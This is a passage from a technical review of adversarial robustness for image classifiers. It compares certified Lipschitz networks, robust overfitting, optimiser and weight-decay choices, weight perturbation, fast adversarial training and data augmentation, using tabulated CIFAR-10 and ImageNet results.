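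*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead changes the optimiser so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. It also removes the convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves the length of every input only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in various directions, and reverses the mixing. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

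Activation functions can also shorten a vector. ReLU, for example, turns (−2, 3) into (0, 3), while MaxMin preserves length by sorting each pair of values, which gives (3, −2). The designs also avoid batch normalisation, which can make the Lipschitz constant grow rapidly with depth. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies tokens together. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

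Coding errors can invalidate a certificate. The usual method of estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code of a method on which LiResNet builds. The flaws allowed a network to certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although many of those images had adversarial examples within that distance.

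### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

These are CIFAR-10 results under ℓ2. The last two networks also trained on generated images.

| Network | Weights | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
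| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

BRONet leads the Cayley network by 9.2 points in certified accuracy at 36/255, but most of this lead comes from the rest of the network, the loss and the data rather than the type of orthogonal layer. Lai and colleagues put several layer types into the same architecture and trained them with the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 77.7% with Cayley layers, 76.8% with SLL and 78.3% with BRONet's layers. The Cayley version had only half as many of these layers, because of memory limits.

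The largest LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy, 2.1 points below the ordinary WRN-28-10 on RobustBench. The true loss of accuracy is probably larger, because the WRN-28-10 was trained without generated images. With generated images, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million weights raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points. This is an unusually large gain, and Hu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs.

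On ImageNet, they trained separate networks for two radii, 36/255 and 1:

| Network | Weights | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
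| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At 36/255, LipNeXt with 2 billion weights is only half a point ahead of BRONet with generated images, although it has more than 20 times as many weights. Its lead in clean accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points, but its clean accuracy of 57.0% is still almost 20 points below the 76.8% of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

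Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can differ a great deal for the same network. Lai and colleagues tested a smaller BRONet, with 81.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, under an ℓ2 version of AutoAttack:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns. The gap widens from 6 to 22 points as the radius grows, so a ranking of networks by certified accuracy at 108/255 may partly reflect how tight their bounds are. LipNeXt's 73.2% at 36/255 is also not comparable with the 73.71% of RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network, because that figure is for an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, which can produce a perturbation 12 times as long.

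### Certificates for ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ2 certificate is weak protection against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by c gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 55c. A certificate at 36/255 therefore covers a uniform change of about 0.65 of a colour step. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 would need a lead of about 2.5 to certify 8/255 under ℓ∞ this way. Lai and colleagues plotted their own networks' leads on training data, and none exceeded 2.0.

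Brau and colleagues give a version of the certificate for ℓ∞. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The top score can then fall by Lε while the runner-up rises by Lε, so a lead of m certifies perturbations up to m/(2L). For L = 1, a lead of 16/255, or about 0.063, certifies 8/255.

ℓ∞-distance networks, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, achieve L = 1 by replacing the weighted sum in each unit with a distance:

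$$u(x) = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b$$

If each input changes by at most ε, each difference |xᵢ − wᵢ| changes by at most ε, and so does the largest difference. For example, with inputs 0.3 and 0.9, both weights 0.5 and b = 0, the differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so the output is the larger of these, 0.4. Changing both inputs by up to 0.03 keeps the output between 0.37 and 0.43. The weights need no constraint, but training can be difficult because the gradient reaches only the input with the largest difference.

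Certified accuracy at 8/255 is low with other methods too. In the CIFAR-10 results that Lai and colleagues collected, the best networks certified 35.3% of images and had clean accuracies of 48.9% and 52.0%. Those networks used interval bounds, which track the range of values each unit could take under any permitted perturbation. BRONet had a much higher clean accuracy of 81.6%, but only 21.0% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 8/255, so it could certify at most 21.0% of images at that radius, fewer than the interval-bound networks.

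### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argued that the Lipschitz constraint itself does not cause the low clean accuracy. If an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes exactly the same decisions. The constraint therefore does not rule out any decision boundary, although the division also shrinks the top score's lead over the others.

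They also proved that essentially any two-class decision boundary has a 1-Lipschitz score with a slope of 1 almost everywhere. One such score is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It gives the largest possible certificates, since each equals the true distance to the boundary. If two classes are a positive distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network has zero error. This is close to Yang and colleagues' existence theorem, but the bound here is global. As a practical check, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it reached 99.96% training accuracy.

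They attributed much of the poor reputation of these networks to the loss. For two classes with labels y = ±1, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}}$$

where τ is the temperature. They multiply the score by τ, whereas many other papers divide by the temperature, so a high τ here is a low temperature in those papers. An ordinary network can make its scores as large as it likes, so τ hardly matters. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, and with the default τ = 1 the loss hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If one image has a correct score of 0.5 and another is wrong by 0.5, the gradient for the wrong one is only 1.6 times as large. Training then spends much of its effort on increasing leads that are already positive. At τ = 20 the ratio is about 22,000, so training concentrates on the mistakes.

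As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average lead, counting wrong answers as negative. For some pairs of classes that don't overlap, the resulting classifier is wrong almost half the time. As τ grows, the network approaches the highest possible training accuracy but can overfit. In experiments with small CIFAR-10 networks of 0.4 million weights, changing τ, or the target lead in other losses, traded clean accuracy against certified accuracy. The most accurate network reached 88.2% on clean images without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout.

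That figure supports the claim about clean accuracy, but not the hope of having both accuracy and robustness, because the curve still shows a trade-off. The existence of a function also doesn't guarantee that a given architecture can approximate it. According to Brau and colleagues, proofs that 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function cover only networks with a single output, and the question is still open for networks that output several class scores.

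### Why clean accuracy still falls

A global bound excludes many networks that are robust in practice. In the earlier grey-level example, dark images lie between 0 and 0.2 and light ones between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose a score stays at 1 up to a grey level of 0.34, then drops to −1 by 0.36. The score is flat around every image, and the dark image at 0.2 can shift by almost 0.15 without being misclassified. But the score's largest slope is 100, so the certificate for that image is only 0.01. Yang and colleagues' theorem requires smoothness only near the images, and this score meets that condition.

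The score 0.35 − x has the same accuracy and certifies the full 0.15, so in principle a global bound need not reduce either accuracy or the certified radius. But to get such a certificate, a network has to keep its slope close to the limit all the way from the image to the boundary. The wide gap between BRONet's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack suggests that trained networks often don't do this.

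Training for a larger radius directly lowers clean accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with 2 billion weights on ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 57.0% with a training radius of 36/255 and 41.0% with a training radius of 1. The architecture was the same, so the 16-point difference must come from the training settings, mainly the larger lead required for each image.

Lai and colleagues attributed the difficulty to limited capacity. They proved that if a network's class of functions is simple enough, its average margin loss on the training images, which penalises small leads, cannot be much lower than its test error. This result rearranges a standard generalisation bound, and it doesn't prove that a Lipschitz constraint keeps test error high, because it allows both training loss and test error to be low. Their proposed loss, which stops rewarding leads that are already large, helped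 a little. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, it raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

The evidence that limited capacity holds these networks back is stronger on large datasets. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 left certified accuracy unchanged.

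On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy seems to be limited by a lack of training data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt beyond 256 million weights, clean accuracy kept rising, but certified accuracy fell until they added generated images. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

Optimisation also accounts for some of the lost accuracy. LipNeXt approximates each orthogonal update to save time, and small errors build up. Hu and colleagues correct them once per epoch by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

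## Optimisers, training schedules and flat minima

Optimisation choices can matter far more in adversarial training than the once-per-epoch correction did for LipNeXt. Stopping training at the right time can raise robust accuracy by eight points, and a better weight decay can raise it by almost six.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack. After they cut the learning rate at 100 epochs, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8%, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust training accuracy kept rising. They called this decline robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, clean test accuracy usually keeps improving for as long as training continues.

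The decline appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and attack limit | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting probably accounts for part of the 50-point gap that Yang and colleagues found between training and test images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) measured a similar gap. After 200 epochs, their 18-layer residual network correctly classified 84% of the training images under PGD attack but only 43% of the test images.

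The loss deteriorates even more than the accuracy. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that the average loss on perturbed test images rose to about 4, compared with 2.3 for assigning equal probability to all ten classes. Misclassified images contributed most of this loss, but the loss also rose on correctly classified images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and got 53.1% robust accuracy from an 18-layer network. Picking the epoch by test accuracy gave 53.3%, so papers that do this may not be overstating robustness by much.

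With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES, against 56.6% for TRADES itself. The TRADES result already depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Some of the gain that researchers had credited to new loss functions therefore came from early stopping.

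Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline, and it gave a lower peak than a sudden drop. Standard regularisers did little better. These are the results for the 18-layer network, each with its best setting:

| Remedy | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanks out a square of the image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
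| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping. With these images, robust accuracy varied widely between epochs, so the low final average reflects instability more than a steady decline. Generated images can also reduce robust overfitting. Wider networks still overfitted, but their best robust accuracy kept rising with width.

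### Weight decay, batch size and optimiser

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings of 21 published methods. Weight decay ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and training length from 30 to 300 epochs, often without comment. They then changed one setting at a time on CIFAR-10, using PGD training and keeping the epoch with the best PGD accuracy:

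| Change | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WRN-34-10 | 85.87 → 86.07% | 46.43 → 52.19% |
| Weight decay 0.0002 to 0.0005 | WRN-34-10 | 86.14 → 86.07% | 48.72 → 52.19% |
| Twice the width | WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 | 86.07 → 86.97% | 52.19 → 53.26% |
| Learning rate raised gradually over 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | 82.52 → 82.45% | 48.51 → 48.26% |
| SGD to Adam | ResNet-18 | 82.52 → 83.20% | 48.51 → 44.04% |
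| SGD to AdamW | ResNet-18 | 82.52 → 81.68% | 48.51 → 42.39% |

Weight decay had over five times the effect of doubling the width. A comparison of two architectures can therefore be very misleading if their weight decays differ. A low weight decay made the network overfit sooner, but even when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began, a weight decay of 0.0005 was still the most robust setting. Rice and colleagues had started from 0.0005, which may be why stronger penalties helped so little in their experiments.

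Clean accuracy barely changed with weight decay, so tuning weight decay improves robustness but doesn't recover the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 2.0 to 2.9 points of robust accuracy to TRADES on WRN-34-10. With matching settings, TRADES then had 1.9 points more robust accuracy than PGD training (53.80% against 51.93%) and 1.9 points less clean accuracy (85.48% against 87.38%).

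*Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also tested weight decay and found an even sharper peak in robust accuracy. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 54.14% at a weight decay of 0.0005, but 49.69% at 0.0004 and 52.67% at 0.0006. Differences this large between such close values may be partly due to chance.

One of the tricks did raise clean accuracy, by 0.9 to 1.9 points across six architectures, and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points. It makes the batch normalisation layers use their stored averages, instead of the current batch's statistics, while PGD attacks a training image. When the layers use the current batch's statistics, every attack step also updates the stored averages, which then include statistics from half-finished attacks.

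Batch size affected robustness mainly when the learning rate was not scaled with it. On WRN-34-10, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. Also quadrupling the learning rate raised it to 55.49%.

The results for Adam and AdamW are harder to interpret. AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, which was 0.0001 here, compared with 0.1 for SGD. If Pang and colleagues kept their default weight decay, AdamW shrank the weights by at most a thousandth as much per update, which could explain much of its 6-point deficit. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks* also found SGD far better, with Adam and three other adaptive optimisers at 37% to 41% accuracy under PGD. But adaptive methods don't always harm robustness. Transformers usually need them, and a WRN-28-10 did equally well with SGD and Lion.

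### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which follows the trained weights θ slowly:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

The copy is then used for testing. With τ = 0.999, it reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about two and a half epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. If the weights keep jumping from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, their average lies closer to the bottom. Stochastic weight averaging, a variant, takes the plain mean of weights saved at several points during training. Averaging adds almost no computation, and Stutz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it improves robust generalisation.

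Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method of Wu, Xia and Wang, attacks the weights as well as the images. For each batch:

1. Run ten steps of PGD on the images with the weights w fixed.
2. Keep those images fixed and move the weights by v, in the direction that most raises the batch's average loss. In each layer, the length of v is at most γ times the length of the weights, with γ around 0.005.
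3. Compute the gradient of the loss at w + v and update the weights with it.
4. Subtract v again.

The net update, with learning rate η, is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+v)$$

Suppose two sets of weights both have a robust training loss of 0.10, but a permitted shift in the weights can raise it to 0.60 for the first set and only 0.12 for the second. Ordinary adversarial training does not favour either set, whereas AWP favours the second because it minimises the loss after the shift.

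These are Wu, Xia and Wang's CIFAR-10 results, with the architecture and data fixed within each row:

| Training | Network | Clean, without → with AWP | AutoAttack, without → with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | WRN-34-10 | 86.07 → 85.57% | 52.60 → 54.04% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.65 → 85.36% | 53.08 → 56.17% |
| MART | WRN-34-10 | 84.17 → 84.43% | 51.10 → 54.23% |
| ImageNet pre-training | WRN-28-10 | 87.89 → 88.33% | 54.92 → 57.39% |
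| Robust self-training | WRN-28-10 | 89.69 → 88.25% | 59.53 → 60.05% |

AWP also nearly eliminated robust overfitting. At the end of training, an 18-layer network trained with AWP had 54.73% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.44% for one trained without it.

The 3.1-point gain for TRADES is probably too high an estimate of AWP's effect. The 53.08% baseline matches the RobustBench figure for the original TRADES network, which used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the AWP version used 0.0005. TRADES networks that Pang and colleagues retrained with a weight decay of 0.0005 and stored averages reached 53.80% to 54.64%, so AWP may have added only 1.5 to 2.4 points.

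*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replicated a gain of about that size on the CIFAR datasets, comparing PGD training with and without AWP over three runs each. AWP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.7 points for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 points for a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-100. On 100 ImageNet classes it lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points and clean accuracy by 2.8, though these results varied a lot between runs. AWP took 19% longer per epoch than PGD training in these runs, whereas Wu, Xia and Wang reported 8%.

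### Whether flat minima cause robustness

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The loss on test images is a slightly different function of the weights from the loss on training images. Weights that minimise the training loss may therefore give a much higher test loss if the minimum is sharp, but only a slightly higher one if it is flat.

Stutz and colleagues measured flatness as the average rise in robust loss when the weights move by a random amount ν:

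$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w+\nu)\big] - L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w)$$

Here L_rob is the loss under PGD, which they recomputed for every shifted network. They limited ν in each layer to a fraction of the length of that layer's weights, up to a half. A second measure used the worst shift instead of the average one, with a much smaller limit. The limits have to be relative because rescaling the weights can change the raw curvature without changing what the network does. Scaling their baseline network's weights up reduced its largest curvature from 1,990 to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but neither affected robustness.

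Stutz and colleagues found that, across many training methods on CIFAR-10, flatter networks had lower robust loss. Flatness also decreased as a network overfitted, so early stopping selects a flatter minimum. Robust loss was more strongly related to flatness under random weight shifts than under worst-case ones. This fits poorly with the usual explanation of AWP, which trains against worst-case shifts. In their plots of loss along worst-case directions, an AWP network even looked particularly sharp.

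Part of the correlation may come from the networks' confidence. Doubling all the class scores leaves every decision the same, but it roughly doubles both the loss on badly misclassified images and the amount that loss changes when the weights move. A more confident network can therefore have a sharper minimum and a higher loss without being any easier to attack. Consistent with this, Stutz and colleagues found that label smoothing and label noise reduced the robust loss much more than the robust error.

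Adam also improved robustness over the baseline of Stutz and colleagues, contrary to the results of Pang and colleagues. This is probably because Stutz and colleagues trained their own networks without early stopping. An optimiser with lower peak robustness can still have higher robustness at the end of training if it overfits less.

Experiments that change flatness directly are better evidence than correlations. When Wu, Xia and Wang increased γ, the minimum became flatter and the gap between training and test robustness shrank. But at γ = 0.02, which gave the flattest minimum, robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random shifts matched the flatness that AWP gave at γ = 0.005 only at γ = 1, where they were as large as the weights themselves and made the network less robust. This also weakens the theoretical case for AWP, which relies on a bound on test error that uses random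 shifts.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tests flatness without any attack on the images. It perturbs the weights as AWP does but trains on clean images. Applied to the loss on attacked images, it would be almost the same method as AWP, so the AWP results give a good idea of what SAM adds to adversarial training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested SAM alone with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong class:

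| ε | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

This attack is weaker than AutoAttack, so the last column is probably too high, but SAM clearly gives no protection at the usual limit.

To find out why SAM helps at 1/255, Crawford and colleagues checked whether each successful perturbation also changed the outputs of four networks trained the same way from other random seeds. A perturbation that does so probably exploits patterns that all the networks learned from the data, while one that doesn't exploits a quirk of one network. At 1/255, about half of the successful attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected the other four, compared with 9% for SAM. The average perturbation needed to change the shared patterns was about 3/255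 with or without SAM, and 13/255 after adversarial training. SAM therefore removes many individual quirks but leaves the network relying on the same fragile patterns. This contradicts the suggestion of Yihao Zhang and colleagues (2024) that networks trained with SAM learn robust features.

Flatness seems to help the robustness a network learns on training images generalise to test images, but it does not produce that robustness by itself.

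### One attack step or many

Fast adversarial training needs less computation than PGD training because it uses a single attack step, usually from a random starting point. It typically fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD collapses within a few epochs because the network has become robust only to the one-step attack. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from robust overfitting, which is gradual and also affects training with many steps.

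Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, compared several methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Attack steps | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 1 | 83.69% | 45.96% | 42.80% |
| N-FGSM, with stronger starting noise | 1 | 80.35% | 48.51% | 44.54% |
| GAT, with a penalty on output changes | 1 | 81.53% | 52.95% | 47.68% |
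| MART | 10 | 82.03% | 53.53% | 47.74% |

The best one-step method here is within a percentage point of plain ten-step PGD training in both clean and robust accuracy. Ten-step training reached 82.52% clean and 48.51% robust accuracy in Pang and colleagues' tests, which used the same architecture, number of epochs and weight decay. On a WRN-34-10, one-step training reached only 44.06% robust accuracy, against 52.19% for ten-step training, but it ran for 15 epochs instead of 110.

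A weaker training attack can also be deliberate. Pang and colleagues tested a method that stops the PGD attack on training images early. In one version, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.52% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.6%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by only 0.9 points, so that test alone would have understated the loss of robustness.

Zhao and colleagues traced catastrophic overfitting to the images that the network classifies with the least confidence. They sorted each batch by confidence in the correct class, split it into four groups, and doubled the attack limit to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when they did this to the highest-confidence group, but could collapse when they did it to the lowest-confidence group. Most images in the lowest group are already misclassified, and they suggest that a strong perturbation teaches the network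 to recognise the perturbation instead of the object. They call this error amplification.

When each batch of 128 images was divided by confidence into 32 groups of four, lowering the perturbation limit to 4/255 for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. The full method uses a limit of 4/255 for about eight images per batch and 12/255 for about eight of the most confident, and it also adjusts the labels of misclassified images. It reached 59.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, 3.9 points above the previous best one-step method. Some of this improvement may not hold under a stronger attack. In a separate test, changing the labels of the least confident images raised accuracy under PGD by 1.40 points but made little difference under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

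In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) also argue that adversarial training pushes too hard on difficult images. They found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network changed its class scores less than unsuccessful ones did. They conclude that the network has already learned to ignore these perturbations and that the decision boundary is too close. A simpler explanation is that the correct class has only a small lead on difficult images to begin with, so a small change is enough to overturn it. Results for MART, which puts extra weight on misclassified images, support their argument better. In Wu, Xia and Wang's comparison on WRN-34-10 without AWP, MART was 2.5 points better than PGD training under 20-step PGD, but 1.5 points worse under AutoAttack.

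### Subtracting the clean gradient

Ye and colleagues' method, ExGrad, chooses the direction of each weight update by trial. It computes three gradients: one on clean images, one on attacked images, and one on attacked images with AWP-shifted weights. It takes a small trial step along each, records how far the correct class's lead changes on the attacked images, and restores the weights. The real update combines the three gradients:

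$$g = \beta_1 g_{\mathrm{clean}} + \beta_2 g_{\mathrm{adv}} + \beta_3 g_{\mathrm{awp}}, \qquad \beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3 = 1, \qquad \sqrt{\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+\beta_3^2} \le R$$

ExGrad picks the coefficients that should improve these leads most, prioritising images whose lead is small or negative. The coefficients can be negative, and a larger R lets them move further from one third each. β₁ soon became negative in nearly every batch. At R = 1, the average coefficients at the best epochs were −0.33, 0.60 and 0.73.

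At R = 0.8, the whole update still moved in the direction that lowers the clean loss, because the other two gradients partly point the same way as the clean one. The network therefore does not necessarily unlearn clean images.

The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for the 100 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | AWP | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | ExGrad, R = 1 |
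|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | 83.00 / 49.12% | 82.62 / 51.07% | 83.75 / 51.25% | 81.19 / 50.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.74 / 51.84% | 86.13 / 53.51% | 85.30 / 53.98% | 84.58 / 52.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-4 | 53.69 / 24.42% | 53.96 / 25.78% | 57.80 / 27.53% | 54.32 / 27.63% |
| ImageNet-100, WRN-28-4 | 75.86 / 44.81% | 73.02 / 43.21% | 73.53 / 45.36% | 71.24 / 45.57% |

ExGrad's most convincing result is on CIFAR-100, where at R = 0.8 it beat AWP by 3.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.75 in robust accuracy, well beyond the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the gains in robust accuracy of 0.2 and 0.5 points could easily be chance. On ImageNet-100, ExGrad beat AWP by 2.2 points under AutoAttack, but it beat plain PGD training by only 0.55 points and had 2.3 points lower clean accuracy than PGD training.

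The evidence for subtraction itself is weaker, because Ye and colleagues tested it with PGD and give no AutoAttack results for that test. They fixed β₁ at different values, with R = 1 on CIFAR-10, and let the other two coefficients adapt. Lowering β₁ from 0 to −0.2 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.44% to 57.40% but reduced clean accuracy from 83.27% to 81.17%. The full method at R = 1 beat AWP by 2.5 points under PGD but was 0.4 points worse under AutoAttack, so some of the benefit of subtraction may be specific to the PGD attack used in training.

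Ye and colleagues also chose which epoch of each run to evaluate by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which could favour a method tuned to PGD. ExGrad takes 45% longer per epoch than AWP, and they did not give AWP the same total training time.

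## Augmentation, label smoothing and generated data

An adversarially trained network resists attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new ones. Better optimisation closes only part of this gap, and extra training images close more of it. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, robustness requires more examples than clean accuracy does because an attacker can exploit small errors in the learned weights.

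### Augmentation and weight averaging

Data augmentation enlarges a training set by altering its images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually pads each image by four pixels on every side, takes a random 32 × 32 crop and flips some of the crops. Rice and colleagues found that, with early stopping, Cutout and Mixup gave almost no further benefit.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) shows that augmentation improves robustness more when combined with weight averaging. Averaging works best when the networks it combines are equally good but make different mistakes. With standard augmentation, robust overfitting makes the later networks worse, which also makes the average worse. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, prevented this decline. Three snapshots from one training run were about equally robust, but on the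 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not.

On a WRN-28-10, weight averaging added 0.8 points of robust accuracy with standard augmentation and about 5 points with CutMix. The table compares the two augmentations on CIFAR-10, both trained with TRADES and weight averaging. The attack combines both versions of APGD with a multi-targeted attack.

| Network | Clean, standard → CutMix | Robust, standard → CutMix |
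|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12 → 80.57% | 50.52 → 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68 → 83.35% | 52.52 → 54.80% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32 → 86.09% | 54.44 → 57.50% |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89 → 86.18% | 55.13 → 58.09% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02 → 87.25% | 57.17 → 60.07% |

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports a standard deviation of only 0.39 points across ten runs of the standard WRN-28-10, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains in robustness. CutMix lowered clean accuracy in the two smaller networks, which may lack the capacity to fit the harder images.

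CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide, while Mixup worked best when it barely blended the images. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that pasting patches preserves fine local detail, while blending images destroys it.

CutMix seems to stop helping when there are enough extra training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images and tried five stronger augmentations. None beat padding, cropping and flipping, which gave 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 62.81% for CutMix.

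### Label smoothing

Label smoothing makes the training targets less extreme. At a strength of 0.1 with ten classes, the target for the correct class is usually 0.91 instead of 1, and the target for each other class is 0.01 instead of 0.

In the same setting, Wang and colleagues found that a strength of 0.1 raised clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12% and robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35%. At 0.4, the gain in robust accuracy almost disappeared. Across five runs at 0.1, the standard deviations were 0.15 points for clean accuracy and 0.12 for robust accuracy, so the gains are probably real but small.

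### From web photographs to generated images

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) used robust self-training with 500,000 web images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. RobustBench lists their WRN-28-10 with 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues found that these images eliminated robust overfitting in a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES, whereas Rice and colleagues had still seen robust accuracy drop by the end of PGD training on a smaller network.

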